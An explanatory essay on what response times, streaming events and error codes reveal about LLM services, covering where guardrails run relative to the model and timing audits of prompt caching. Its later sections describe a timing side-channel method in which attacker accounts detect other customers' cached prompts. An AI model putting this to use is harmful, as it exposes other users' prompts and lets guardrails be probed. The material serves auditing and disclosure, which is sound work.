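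Some headers support a weaker claim than they appear to. OpenAI's *API Overview* explains that customers can attach their own identifier to each request. If a request times out, the customer can send the identifier to OpenAI's support staff, who can check whether and when the company received the request. This is valuable because a timeout gives the customer almost no other evidence. But a request that OpenAI received may still have failed a check or expired in the queue before reaching the model.

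A streamed response arrives as a series of labeled events, and their order can show how far a request got. OpenAI's *Streaming events* lists one called "response.created", which the server sends when it creates a response. This event doesn't show that the model has begun to write, because the server can create a response object without any text. According to EmbeddedLLM's *Events Reference*, a gateway for the open-source model engine vLLM sends the event as soon as the connection is established.

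Timing the first data from that gateway would therefore measure little more than the network. The relevant event is "response.output_item.added", which EmbeddedLLM sends later, when the model starts to generate a message. The text then follows in pieces. The first event shows that the gateway accepted the connection, the later one shows that a model has processed the prompt, and the text shows that a model is answering. A client can also time the interval between the events, which is far more informative than the total time.

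The opening event in Anthropic's streams, "message_start", normally names the requested model. If a classifier declines the request before any output and the customer has turned on fallback, the event names the fallback model instead. The reason for stopping is empty in this event and arrives in a later one. A customer who closes the connection as soon as the first data arrives, to get a clean timing, may therefore miss the information needed to interpret the timing.

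The same problem affects token counts on OpenAI's API. *Responses API streaming*, a guide on the company's developer forum, says that the true usage figures arrive only with the event that marks the response as complete. If a stream breaks off early, the customer has some text, which shows that a model was writing, but no final count. In general, users have the least evidence about requests that fail in unusual ways, which are often the ones they most want to explain.

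### What operators can see

An operator can log what happened to a request instead of inferring it from response time. The system described in *Persona Guardrail* records the guardrail's decision on every request it processes, along with the policy version, the time the check took and the final outcome. It also counts rejections for excessive length separately. With such a log, an engineer can look up whether a fast reply was a length rejection or a block, and how long the guardrail took.

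Such records still have limits. *Persona Guardrail* points out that the proportion of prompts a guardrail blocks is not an estimate of how often it is wrong. To measure its mistakes, someone has to judge a sample of the prompts independently. The routine records also omit the text of prompts and replies, so an auditor who had only those records could tell where a request stopped but not whether it should have stopped there.

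Experimenters with inside access can distinguish refusals that look alike to a user. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed a guardrail in front of two open models and tested each combination with 100 prompts from a collection of harmful requests. When the guardrail blocked a prompt, the system returned a fixed sentence without running the model, so no prompt could count as both a block and a model refusal.

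This made the guardrail's share easy to count. Zhang and colleagues knew the fixed sentence, so they searched for exact copies of it. They excluded similar sentences because some would have been the models' own refusals. They then used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining replies. Repeating this step changed the count by no more than one point.

When the guardrail read the text as sent, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts, and the models refused another 34 to 44. A user would have seen 62 to 74 refusals and might well have attributed all of them to the guardrail, which had produced fewer than half. A second run gave almost the same split. The figures come from one guardrail, two fairly small models and a deliberately harmful set of prompts, so the proportions would be different on a commercial service. The counting method would still apply there, and it gives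 an exact number of blocks without measuring response time.

An operator can add this to any service whose guardrail runs before the model and replies in its place. An outsider can't simply do the same, because they don't know in advance which sentence comes from the guardrail. The count also doesn't show how much harm the guardrail prevented, since the model might have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway.

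### Combining weak signals

Defenders of timing can accept nearly all of this and still object to the comparison, because a customer can use response time and status codes together. Two weak signals can support a conclusion that neither could support alone.

Suppose a customer wants to know whether a reply came from a semantic cache, and believes that one reply in eleven does, which is odds of 1 to 10. Let $S$ mean that the gateway returned a stored answer, $M$ that the model wrote a new one, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ be two observations. If the observations are independent once it is known which of the two happened, then

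$$\frac{P(S \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(M \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid S)}{P(E_1 \mid M)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid S)}{P(E_2 \mid M)}$$

Suppose the odds that a reply came from the cache start at 1 to 10, and the cache is 10 times as likely as the model to produce a fast reply. A fast reply then makes the odds even, or a 50% chance. If the reply also matches an earlier one word for word, and such a match is 8 times as likely from the cache as from the model, the odds become 8 to 1, or about 89%. These numbers are invented, but they show how timing could contribute a great deal without being decisive.

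Multiplying the two signals assumes that they are independent, and they may not be. If the question was about the capital of France, the model might write "Paris" every time, and a one-word reply is quick as well as identical. The simple question would then explain both the speed and the matching text, so multiplying would count the same evidence twice. In the worst case, the matching text adds nothing and the chance stays at 50%. The customer would do better to ask for a paragraph, which a model is unlikely to repeat exactly or to finish quickly. Combining signals works best when they are unlikely to mislead for the same reason, as with a response time and a header that reports a cache hit.

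Their second reply is that many users have no other evidence to combine with response time. Developers who call an API can see status codes, token counts and event names. A person using a chat app sees only the text and how long it took to arrive, and the app's designers may have replaced every error with the same apology. Knowing that a usage record would be better evidence doesn't help that person.

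Timing also has the advantage that users can measure it themselves instead of relying on the operator's reports. A header can be wrong because of a software fault, and a provider's documentation may describe a system that has since changed. Response times are ambiguous, but they result from what the service actually did, so they can expose a report that is inconsistent with them. In audits of prompt caching, for example, measured times have sometimes contradicted the reported counts of cached tokens. The operator can still affect the times by deliberately delaying replies.

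## Does a rejected input stop before the model starts work?

Even if a rejection arrives too fast for the main model to have written it, the model may already have started work on the request. Whether it did depends on when the service runs its checks.

Suppose a guardrail takes 80 milliseconds to check a prompt and the main model takes 500 milliseconds to produce its first token. Assume also that there is no network delay or queue, so the model spends all 500 milliseconds on prefill.

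### Four ways to arrange the checks

In the simplest arrangement, the service checks the prompt before running the model. A rejected prompt never reaches the model, and the service returns a block after 80 milliseconds. An accepted prompt goes through both steps, so the first word of the reply arrives after 580 milliseconds.

A service can save accepted users the extra 80 milliseconds by starting the guardrail and the model at the same time and canceling the model if the guardrail blocks the prompt. A block still arrives after 80 milliseconds, but an accepted reply now begins after 500 milliseconds. By the time a block arrives, the model has been processing the prompt for about a sixth of the time it needs to produce its first token, so the fast rejection shows only that the model did not answer.

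Canceling a request may not stop the model immediately. The service can send the block message without waiting for the model to stop, so the user would measure 80 milliseconds even if the model went on to finish a reply that nobody saw. On a busy service, the request might instead spend those 80 milliseconds in the queue, so that the service admitted it but the model never processed it.

A more cautious service starts the guardrail and the model together but releases nothing until the guardrail has reached a verdict and the model has its first token ready. A block and the first word of an accepted reply then both take 500 milliseconds, even though the guardrail checks every prompt and reaches each verdict after 80 milliseconds. A tester who sees these equal times might wrongly conclude that the service doesn't check prompts, or that the main model writes the refusals itself.

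The total times would still differ. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 100-token answer would finish after about 2.5 seconds, while a preset block message could arrive in full after half a second. But a short refusal written by the main model would also finish early, so an early finish doesn't show that a guardrail blocked the request. And if the service waits for the model's whole reply before releasing anything, a block can take as long as the answer it replaces.

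A service can also check only the generated text, as Deng and colleagues inferred that two chatbots did. The guardrail then can't block anything until the model has generated some text. Even if it checked only the first token, the block would arrive after at least 580 milliseconds. If it waited for 50 tokens, the model would finish the fiftieth after 1,480 milliseconds and the block would arrive after 1,560. Any block from such a service therefore shows that the model processed the whole prompt.

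| Arrangement | Block arrives | First word of an accepted reply | What the main model has done when the block arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first, then run the model | 80 ms | 580 ms | Nothing |
| Run both, cancel the model on a block | 80 ms | 500 ms | Part of the prefill |
| Run both, release nothing until both finish | 500 ms | 500 ms | All of the prefill, and the first token |
| Check only the generated text | 580 ms or later | 500 ms if text streams during the check, later if the service holds it back | All of the prefill, and some text |

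Someone who times only rejections can't tell whether a service checks the input before starting the model or starts both together and cancels the model if the check blocks the input, because both designs return a rejection after 80 milliseconds. Accepted requests take longer when the check runs first, by the length of the check. But an outsider who sees the first word after 580 milliseconds doesn't know whether the model took 500 milliseconds after a check or 580 without waiting for one.

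The pattern also changes if the check is slower than the model. Let $c$ be the time the check takes and $m$ the time to the model's first token. If the service checks first, a blocked request takes $c$ and an accepted one takes $c + m$. If it runs the model alongside the check and cancels the model on a block, a blocked request takes $c$ and an accepted one takes $m$. If it waits for both, either request takes the longer of $c$ and $m$.

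Suppose the check takes 700 milliseconds instead of 80. If the service streams text while the check runs and cancels the reply on a block, the user would see the first word after 500 milliseconds and about ten tokens by the time the reply is cut off at 700. To the user, the reply would appear to have been flagged, although the check covered only the prompt. A reply that breaks off partway therefore shows that a model had started generating text, but it doesn't prove that the service checks that text.

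An operator's choice between these designs depends partly on how often it blocks prompts. If it blocks 10 of 1,000 requests, checking first would delay each of the 990 accepted requests by 80 milliseconds, or 79 seconds in total. Running the check and the model at the same time, and canceling the model when a prompt is blocked, would waste 80 milliseconds of the model's work on each of the 10 blocked requests, or less than a second in total. If the service blocked half of its requests, the waste would rise to 40 seconds, and checking first would look more attractive.

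### What the documentation describes

Several companies document a check that runs before the model. IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* states that IBM does not submit flagged input to the model. IBM returns "[The input was rejected as inappropriate]" for a rejected prompt and replaces flagged text in a reply with "[Potentially harmful text removed]". A customer who sees the first message therefore learns more from its wording than from how quickly it arrived.

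*Persona Guardrail* describes Uber's system, which also checks each request before the company's AI agent starts work on it. An agent is a program in which a model can take actions, such as looking up a booking, as well as write text. The system then checks the agent's response before the user sees it. The designers ruled out running either check in the background because each must be able to block what it checks.

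OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs the input check, or guardrail, at the same time as the model by default. If the guardrail blocks the prompt, an error ends the run, but OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model may already have used tokens or run tools by then. Developers can make the model wait for the guardrail by changing the runInParallel setting.

That warning means a rejected prompt may already have reached the model. Whether the check runs first also affects more than response time. If the model has only started reading a question, little is lost by canceling it, but if it has already sent an email, canceling it won't undo that. OpenAI advises developers to run the check first when starting the agent would be too costly or risky, and to run both together when speed matters more.

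Developers can test the predicted times on their own applications by changing the setting. If the model starts only after the check finishes, accepted replies should be delayed by the length of the check, and blocks should take about the same time as before. In an application that passes work from one agent to another, the SDK runs an agent's input guardrails only if that agent is first in the workflow, so an input guardrail on a later agent adds no delay.

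The least clearly documented arrangement is to release nothing until both the check and the model have finished. Amazon's Bedrock service might work this way, since its documentation doesn't specify whether the model has started when a guardrail blocks a prompt. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, AWS charges for the guardrail's check of a blocked prompt but not for the model. If the guardrail blocks the reply instead, the customer pays for both. These charges fit a service that checks first, but AWS could start the model early and absorb the cost when a guardrail blocks the prompt.

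A customer could learn more by timing the same model with and without a guardrail. If Bedrock checks the prompt before starting the model, the guardrail should delay the first word of replies to accepted prompts. If Bedrock runs the check and the model at the same time and the check finishes first, it should add almost no delay. The customer would have to turn off checks on the reply, because they can also delay the first word.

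It is also unclear whether Azure's model waits for the filter to check the prompt, because Microsoft doesn't explain this. Microsoft acknowledges in its performance advice that filtering adds latency, but that doesn't establish that the model waits. Even if the prompt check ran alongside the model and was fast enough not to delay accepted requests, the latency could come from checking replies, which Azure does by default before releasing them.

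The order of events on Azure also doesn't show whether the check finishes before the model starts. In the sample streams in Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the filter's results for the prompt arrive before the first piece of the reply. That would happen if the service checked the prompt first, but also if it ran the check and the model at the same time and the check finished before the first token.

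The documentation is much clearer about generated text. By default, Microsoft collects the reply in chunks and checks each one before sending it. With the optional Asynchronous Filter setting, the user receives each token immediately while the filter runs in the background. If the filter finds a violation, Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is around 250 tokens, or five seconds of generation at 20 milliseconds per token.

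In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The filter rates the prompt as safe, and the reply begins to stream. After checking a stretch of about 990 characters, the filter detects protected material and stops the reply. The customer has already seen part of the model's answer, so the request must have reached the model.

Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company that makes an AI gateway, describes a version in between. For most model providers, its gateway holds each batch of streamed text until the guardrail allows it. If the guardrail blocks a batch, the gateway sends the user a preset message instead and ends the stream, but it does not recall earlier batches. The gateway also rejects a request if it can't complete a check, whereas Azure lets a request through unfiltered when its filter fails. A slow rejection from this gateway could therefore mean that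 the check on the prompt never finished and the model received nothing.

*Persona Guardrail* describes two other well-known systems only briefly. It classes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails as a rule-based toolkit, and it describes Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as classifiers for both prompts and replies, which Anthropic trained from a written policy. Neither description establishes whether the main model starts before the prompt check finishes. Anthropic's guidance to customers about refusals doesn't establish this either.

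When a service uses an agent, it can block a request at more points. A Microsoft preview feature lets customers check the action an agent proposes, such as a search, and the data it returns. Suppose the model in the example writes a 30-token action and the guardrail then takes 80 milliseconds to block it. The user would see a rejection after about 1.2 seconds and no text from the model, much as if a slow guardrail had blocked the prompt, even though the model had already processed the whole prompt and proposed an action.

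On Microsoft's platform, an agent's guardrail also replaces the guardrail of the underlying model. The same model can therefore run behind different checks depending on whether a customer calls it directly or through an agent. A tester who works out how the checks are arranged in one case can't assume the same arrangement in the other.

### How long the checks take

The hypothetical 80-millisecond check is realistic, though a well-designed guardrail can be faster. In the *Persona Guardrail* load test, the typical check hardly slowed down as traffic to a single AI chip rose from 5 to 50 requests per second, but the slowest checks took longer.

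| Share of checks finished | Time across the load test |
|---|---|
| 50% | 19 to 25 ms |
| 90% | 57 to 61 ms |
| 99% | 77 ms at 5 requests per second, 104 ms at 50 |

These times cover only the guardrail model, not the network or the rest of the application, so a user would wait longer for a block. Even at the lightest load, the slowest 1% of checks took at least three times as long as the median. A tester who measured a few quick blocks and then attributed every slower response to the main model would misclassify some ordinary checks.

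The guardrail is fast partly because it produces only one token and partly because it reuses most of its prefill. About 93% of the tokens it receives are instructions and policy text that stay the same from one request to the next. A prompt cache stores the prefill for these tokens, so the guardrail has to process only the remaining 7% or so for each check.

In a separate comparison in the same paper, the chosen model took a median of 95 milliseconds, several times the median in the load test. Uber's newer serving setup cut the time for a check by about 30%, which would reduce 95 milliseconds only to about 67. The two tests must also have differed in other ways, so neither number is a general speed for this guardrail.

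An operator might not use the fastest guardrail because it may reject too many legitimate requests. In Uber's comparison, the fastest model took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set, while the chosen model approved 99% to 100%. Three other models had medians between 150 and 170 milliseconds. Uber also tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving overhead kept them from consistently meeting its target of under 100 milliseconds. A company that builds its guardrail on another provider's model may therefore take noticeably longer to block an input than one that runs its own.

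Microsoft's rough guide for Azure, 50 to 100 milliseconds per check, is in the same range. Delays of this size are easy to see in a rejection but hard to detect in an accepted reply. For example, GPT-5.5's median wait of about 1.3 seconds would grow by only 2% if a 25-millisecond check came first. An outsider could notice that such a service rejects some prompts quickly and still be unable to tell whether the model waits for the check.

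### Format errors and content blocks

A service can usually detect a format error without running a model, whereas a guardrail has to interpret the prompt. If a request is so badly formed that the service can't locate the prompt, neither the guardrail nor the main model receives any input. This is true in all four arrangements, so a malformed request is the clearest case of an input that stops before the model starts.

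Other invalid requests can get further. A well-formed request can have too long a prompt, and a setting that only some models support might pass the gateway and then cause an error in the software that runs the chosen model. Invalid requests can therefore be rejected at different points, though even these checks would normally come before prefill.

Error codes don't always distinguish format errors from content blocks. Microsoft has listed both a content filter and an input limit as causes of a 400 error on Azure. The response to a blocked prompt does carry a more specific code, "content_filter", but the accompanying message can mislead. In an example from Microsoft, the message is "The response was filtered", while a separate field identifies the prompt as the problem. A user who saw only the message might think the model had written a response.

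Billing rules provide some evidence about when a service raises each error, but less than they seem to. An earlier version of Microsoft's cost guide for Foundry, its AI platform, linked charges to whether the service had done any processing. It said Microsoft charged for 400 errors from a content filter or an input limit, but not for 401 errors caused by a bad key or 429 errors caused by a rate limit.

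"Processing" in that guide doesn't necessarily mean that the main model ran. A service can detect an over-long prompt just by counting tokens, and Azure's filter uses separate classification models. Microsoft says in its streaming guide that the charge for a blocked prompt is for "prompt evaluation", which could mean the filter's work alone. Microsoft has since removed the list of charged and uncharged errors from the cost guide, and now tells customers that status codes alone don't determine whether it bills for a request.

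Format errors are still a useful timing baseline. Suppose the service in the example returns one after 5 milliseconds. If the service runs the guardrail first, or cancels the main model when the guardrail blocks an input, a content rejection arrives 75 milliseconds later than a format error. That gap is a fair estimate of the extra time the guardrail takes. If the service releases nothing until both the guardrail and the main model's prefill have finished, the gap is 495 milliseconds, and a tester might conclude that the guardrail is unusually slow when prefill caused the delay.

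The prompt-length test can help correct that mistake. If the service waits for the model before refusing an input, the time to refuse should grow with prompt length as fast as the time to answer an accepted input, even though the model did not write the refusal.

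## How many measurements are needed, and what audits of prompt caching found

To find out whether a service runs an 80-millisecond check before the model or alongside it, a tester has to detect an 80-millisecond difference in response times that vary by hundreds of milliseconds. This requires averaging many requests, so that random delays partly cancel out. The smaller the difference is compared with the noise, the more requests are needed.

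### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose a tester sends two equal groups of requests that differ in one respect, such as whether a guardrail is on, and compares the average response times. The tester accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does (the power). The standard formula for the number of requests in each group is

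$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the response times, measured as their standard deviation, and $\delta$ is the difference the tester hopes to find. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

With a spread of 300 milliseconds in response times, detecting a difference of 400 milliseconds takes about 9 requests per group, and detecting a difference of 50 milliseconds takes about 565. Detecting the 80-millisecond check would take about 221. Halving the difference or doubling the spread quadruples the number of requests needed.

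The formula assumes that the two groups have the same spread, that no measurement affects another, and that the tester knows the spread and fixes the number of requests in advance. It also assumes that the averages roughly follow a bell curve, which they do if the samples are large enough or the individual times roughly follow one themselves.

Most replies take about the same time, but a few take several times as long because of a queue, a retry or a network fault. If eight of nine requests take one second and the ninth takes ten, that one delay raises the average from one second to two. The increase is more than twice the 400-millisecond difference that the nine requests were supposed to detect.

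Keeping only the quickest response, as Bortz and colleagues did with websites, avoids the long tail of slow responses. But this is risky when testing for caching, because one accidental cache hit among the supposed misses would make the quickest times in both groups look alike.

Response times also depend on one another. If the service is busy for a minute, every request in that minute is slow, so a tester learns much less from 50 requests sent in that minute than from 50 spread over a day. In *SILENT*, Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues (2025) showed with simulated data that several standard tests raise too many false alarms when neighboring measurements rise and fall together. They also reanalyzed timings of an encryption library in which an earlier tool had reported a leak that nobody could find in the code. The evidence for the leak disappeared once they allowed for the dependence between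 measurements.

Mixing the two kinds of request in random order, as Epoch AI did with long and short prompts, limits this problem. Testers can also estimate the spread from a trial run, but the estimate may be poor. Dunsche and colleagues built a login page that took slightly longer for usernames it recognized, and used 10,000 trial measurements to predict how many they would need to detect the difference. They predicted 1,061 on a local network and needed about 1,200, but over an internet connection they predicted 1,846 and needed about 7,000. Between continents, the trial run was too noisy for them to calculate a prediction.

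With a very large sample, however, a test will flag even a difference of a fraction of a millisecond, which could come from the way the tester's own program sends the two kinds of request. Dunsche and colleagues therefore have the tester set a threshold for the smallest difference that matters, and their method reports a leak only if the evidence shows that the difference exceeds that threshold.

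### The Stanford audit of 2024

A timing audit is a statistical test that compares response times under two conditions to detect a hidden mechanism. Prompt caching is the best-tested subject for such an audit because some providers report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. A tester can infer from timing whether a request was a cache hit, then check the inference against the provider's report. Few other hidden mechanisms allow this check.

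In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues at Stanford University examined 17 providers in September and early October 2024 to find out which cached prompts and whether one customer's prompt could speed up the response to another's.

Each prompt was 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, which the models processed as 5,000 tokens. The chance that two prompts begin with the same 15 letters is less than one in 10²⁵, so a new random prompt was practically certain to be a cache miss.

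To attempt a cache hit, Gu and colleagues first sent a random prompt up to 25 times from an account acting as the victim. They then sent a second prompt from an account acting as the attacker and timed the response. In the first round, the second prompt was an exact copy of the first. In later rounds, it shared only the first 95% of the text, so a fast response could not come from a store of complete replies. They limited every reply to one token, which made the total response time equal to the time to first token.

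They collected 250 times for attempted hits and 250 for misses, in random order, and compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test doesn't use averages. For every moment $t$, it compares the share of each group that has arrived by then, and it takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_t \left[F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right]$$

If 70% of attempted hits but only 20% of misses arrive within 300 milliseconds, and the gap is no wider at any other cutoff, $D$ is 0.5. A few very slow replies hardly affect $D$, because each reply counts once however late it arrives. The test does not depend on the shape of the distribution, but the measurements must still be independent.

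The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if caching made no difference. For two groups of $n$ measurements, it is roughly

$$p \approx e^{-nD^2}$$

Gu and colleagues reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million), and they lowered this threshold further when they ran several tests on one service. With 250 measurements per group, the formula gives a p-value of 10⁻⁸ when $D$ is about 0.27. At the usual 5% level, a $D$ of 0.11 would have been enough.

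The audit had four rounds. The first repeated the same prompt from the same user. The other three used prompts with a shared beginning, sent first by the same user, then by two users in one organization, and finally by users in different organizations. A service went on to the next round only if the audit had detected caching in the one before. With 25 priming requests for each attempted cache hit, one test used about 34 million prompt tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 on the chat models.

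The audit found caching at 8 of the 17 providers and sharing between unrelated customers at 7. Many results were far beyond the significance threshold. For example, the p-value for sharing between Perplexity customers was about 10⁻⁷³. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the audit found sharing within an organization but not between organizations, as the two companies' documentation described. OpenAI still counts among the 7 because its embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, shared a cache between customers.

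These results are from autumn 2024. Gu and colleagues reported them to the providers that October and waited at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations or correcting their documentation. According to *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), providers now restrict sharing to a single account, which may cover an organization, a workspace or a project.

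### Caches that timing did not reveal

The timing tests detected no cache at the other nine providers, but at least one of them, DeepSeek, had one. DeepSeek had announced its cache, and its responses included the number of tokens read from it, so Gu and colleagues could confirm that their attempted hits had succeeded. The response times still showed no significant difference (p = 0.75), even with 5,000-token prompts and 250 measurements per group.

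Some of the positive results would have been missed with fewer priming requests. With one or five priming requests, the tests for cache sharing between customers on OpenAI's embedding model gave p-values between 0.08 and 0.41. With 25, the p-value fell to about 10⁻¹⁹. This is probably because the service had several servers with separate caches and assigned requests to them at random, so one or five requests rarely put the prompt on the server that later handled the attacker's request. In one series of 25 identical requests, only six responses took less than 40 milliseconds, and the first of these was the tenth response. The other 19 took between 76 and 280 milliseconds.

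Repeating a prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a hit. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (2026) reports a similar pattern. For prompts with about 2,400 cacheable tokens, 47% of the first five repeat requests were hits, rising to 89% over the first 50. With about 4,100 tokens or more, every repeat was a hit. Each figure comes from only three trials.

If only a fraction $h$ of the attempted hits succeed, the average difference between the groups shrinks to $h$ times the time a hit saves, and the sample-size formula gives $1/h^2$ times as many requests, or about 4.5 times as many at a hit rate of 47%. Failed attempts also limit the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic $D$. If only a fifth of attempts succeed, $D$ will be around 0.2 at most, so 250 measurements per group would almost never reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸, however fast the hits were.

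A single request can be hard to classify even when the p-value is very small. Gu and colleagues measured how well it can be done by ranking responses from fastest to slowest and calculating how reliably the fast ones were attempted hits. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Most services scored around 0.8. The very fastest responses were almost always attempted hits, but many other attempted hits took as long as misses.

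The score also depended on prompt length. In further tests on three services, it was high and fairly stable above about 1,000 tokens but fell to chance as the prompts became very short, so a timing audit can measure almost nothing with an ordinary twenty-word question. The score fell in the same way when the two prompts shared less of their opening text.

### Direct calls and calls through OpenRouter

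*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) applied nearly the same method between November 12 and December 8, 2025, to test whether a gateway undoes the separation between customers. The gateway, OpenRouter, gives its users access to many companies' models. By default, it passes on their requests under its own credentials, so a provider that keeps a separate cache for each organization may treat all OpenRouter users as one organization.

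Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks. Each test had 250 pairs of measurements and used prompts of 4,096 tokens, of which the first 3,891 matched. He alternated misses and attempted hits. He called the providers directly, then through OpenRouter's default credentials, and then through OpenRouter with each user's own provider key. He kept the 10⁻⁸ threshold for timing and recorded the cached-token counts.

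Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts when he called Groq, OpenAI and Fireworks directly, but he found it for all three when he used OpenRouter's default credentials. In the test with two OpenRouter accounts, Groq reported cached tokens for every request and OpenAI reported them for 4.8% of requests. The evidence for Fireworks was a timing difference with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own keys.

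The table gives a selection of the results, in seconds.

| Provider, route and accounts | Average miss | Average attempted hit | p-value | Cached tokens reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, direct, same account | 0.460 | 0.766 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |
| OpenAI, direct, same account | 0.825 | 0.784 | 0.13 | Yes |
| OpenAI, OpenRouter default, same account | 0.940 | 0.572 | 0.0045 | Yes |
| Groq, OpenRouter default, different accounts | 0.396 | 0.365 | 0.0017 | Yes |
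| Fireworks, OpenRouter default, different accounts | 0.428 | 0.386 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | No |
| OpenAI, OpenRouter default, different accounts | 0.574 | 0.858 | 0.61 | For 4.8% of requests |
| OpenAI, OpenRouter with own keys, different accounts | 1.58 | 1.27 | 0.16 | No |

The first row is the strongest evidence here against treating a fast response as the sign of a cache hit. Groq's token counts confirmed that its cache was working, yet the attempted hits were about 0.3 seconds slower on average than the misses. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still found a highly significant difference between the two groups.

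Two explanations fit those numbers. Most hits may have been faster, with a few extremely slow ones raising the average. Eight replies delayed by ten seconds each would raise the average of 250 replies by 0.32 seconds, more than the whole gap. Or most hits may have been slower, perhaps because Groq sent them to a busier server that held the cached text. In either case, a tester who compared only the averages would have concluded there was no cache.

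In the second row, the timing test missed a cache that OpenAI's token counts confirmed. Timing had worked on the same model, GPT-4o mini, a year earlier, when Gu and colleagues detected caching with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶ for prompts with a shared beginning. The later test used somewhat shorter prompts and sent them from Virginia instead of California, and OpenAI may have changed its servers in the meantime.

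The size of the average difference was also a poor guide. A difference of 368 milliseconds on OpenAI, where caching was confirmed, fell short of the threshold, while 42 milliseconds on Fireworks passed it easily. The Fireworks times must have been much more consistent. In the last row, the attempted hits were 310 milliseconds faster on average, even though the token counts showed no sharing.

Token counts and timing each revealed caching that the other missed. Across the 18 tests, the token counts showed caching in nine, including the one where it affected only 4.8% of requests. Timing reached the 10⁻⁸ threshold in two of those nine, but it also detected caching in three Fireworks tests where the token counts had shown none.

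A looser threshold would have helped, at a price. At the 5% level, timing would have found five of the nine instead of two. But it would also have reported sharing between two Groq accounts that Fahey called directly, where the table in his paper gives a p-value of 0.008 and Groq reported no cached tokens. (His text gives a range of 0.13 to 0.69 for the direct tests between accounts, so that row may contain an error.)

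Timing could not have detected the 4.8% hit rate at either level. There were about 12 hits in 250 attempts, so even if every hit had been faster than every miss, $D$ would have been only about 0.05. But because the prompts were random, even a few reports of cached tokens were strong evidence that the two accounts shared a cache.

### What strengthens or weakens the signal

Anything that lengthens prefill makes a cache hit easier to detect. Addagada measured this in *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) on a single Nvidia A100 chip running a model with 7 billion weights. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds on a miss and 32.8 on a hit. With 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7.

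The savings were therefore about 117 milliseconds for the longer opening and 65 milliseconds for the shorter one. Addagada took the times from the server's counters, which exclude network delay. If response times measured from outside had a spread of 300 milliseconds, an outsider would need about 104 requests per group to detect the first saving and 330 to detect the second, according to the formula.

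In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions one at a time on their own servers. They measured how much the distributions of hit and miss times overlapped, from 0% (completely separate) to 100% (identical).

The response times of cache hits and misses overlapped less when the shared opening was longer, as expected, and also when the model was larger. For a model with half a billion weights, the difference between hits and misses was negligible at every length tested. For models with 13 and 70 billion weights, the difference became visible at shorter lengths.

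Faster chips made hits harder to detect. The same 7-billion-weight model processed misses much more quickly on an H100 than on the older A100, so a hit saved less time. In Addagada's results, hits were especially easy to detect on an Apple M4 computer, where a shared opening of only 781 tokens cut the wait from 1,861 milliseconds to 173, even though the model was smaller than the one on the A100.

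Heavy traffic did the most to hide the difference between cache hits and misses. As Pennas and colleagues sent more requests per second, most of the delay came from waiting for other requests, and hits became almost as slow as misses. At the highest rates, they could hardly distinguish the two for any model on either chip. A tester may therefore find a cache during a quiet period but miss it with the same test a few hours later, when traffic is heavier.

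The evidence conflicts only on model size. Pennas and colleagues found that hits were easier to identify on larger models when the hardware was fixed, but Gu and colleagues tested Llama models of many sizes on Fireworks and found no clear relationship between size and how well they could identify hits. A commercial provider may run its larger models on more chips, which would shorten prefill and cancel the advantage. An outsider therefore can't assume from a model's size alone that its cache will be easy to detect.

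On commercial services, the reduction in response time can be modest even when the cache works. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Break the Cache*, ran research agents with standing instructions of 10,000 tokens on four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the best caching setting for each model, the average time to first token fell by 6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 13% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31% for GPT-4o. When they let GPT-4o cache the whole conversation, the average time to first token was 9% longer than with no caching.

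The same team also tried instructions of 500 tokens, which are too short to cache. At the time, OpenAI's models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 required at least 1,024 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro required 4,096. The supposedly cached requests should have taken as long as the others, but on three of the models they were 10% to 18% slower. Lumer and colleagues attribute this to ordinary variation in the servers. That variation was larger than the saving from caching they had measured for Gemini and about the same size as the saving for GPT-5.2.

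### What a null result can show

When a timing audit finds no difference, the service may have no cache, or the saving may have been too small to detect with the number of requests sent. The sample-size formula can also give the smallest difference that a test is likely to detect. With 250 requests per group and a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds, a comparison of averages at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 75 milliseconds. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, the difference must be about 175 milliseconds to have the same chance of detection. The saving that Addagada measured was 117 milliseconds, which is between the two, so the stricter test would probably miss it.

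The attempted cache hits may also have failed, as many did on OpenAI's embedding model. If the provider reports cached-token counts, the tester can use them to rule this out. Otherwise, the tester can send more priming requests and use prompts well above the minimum length for caching.

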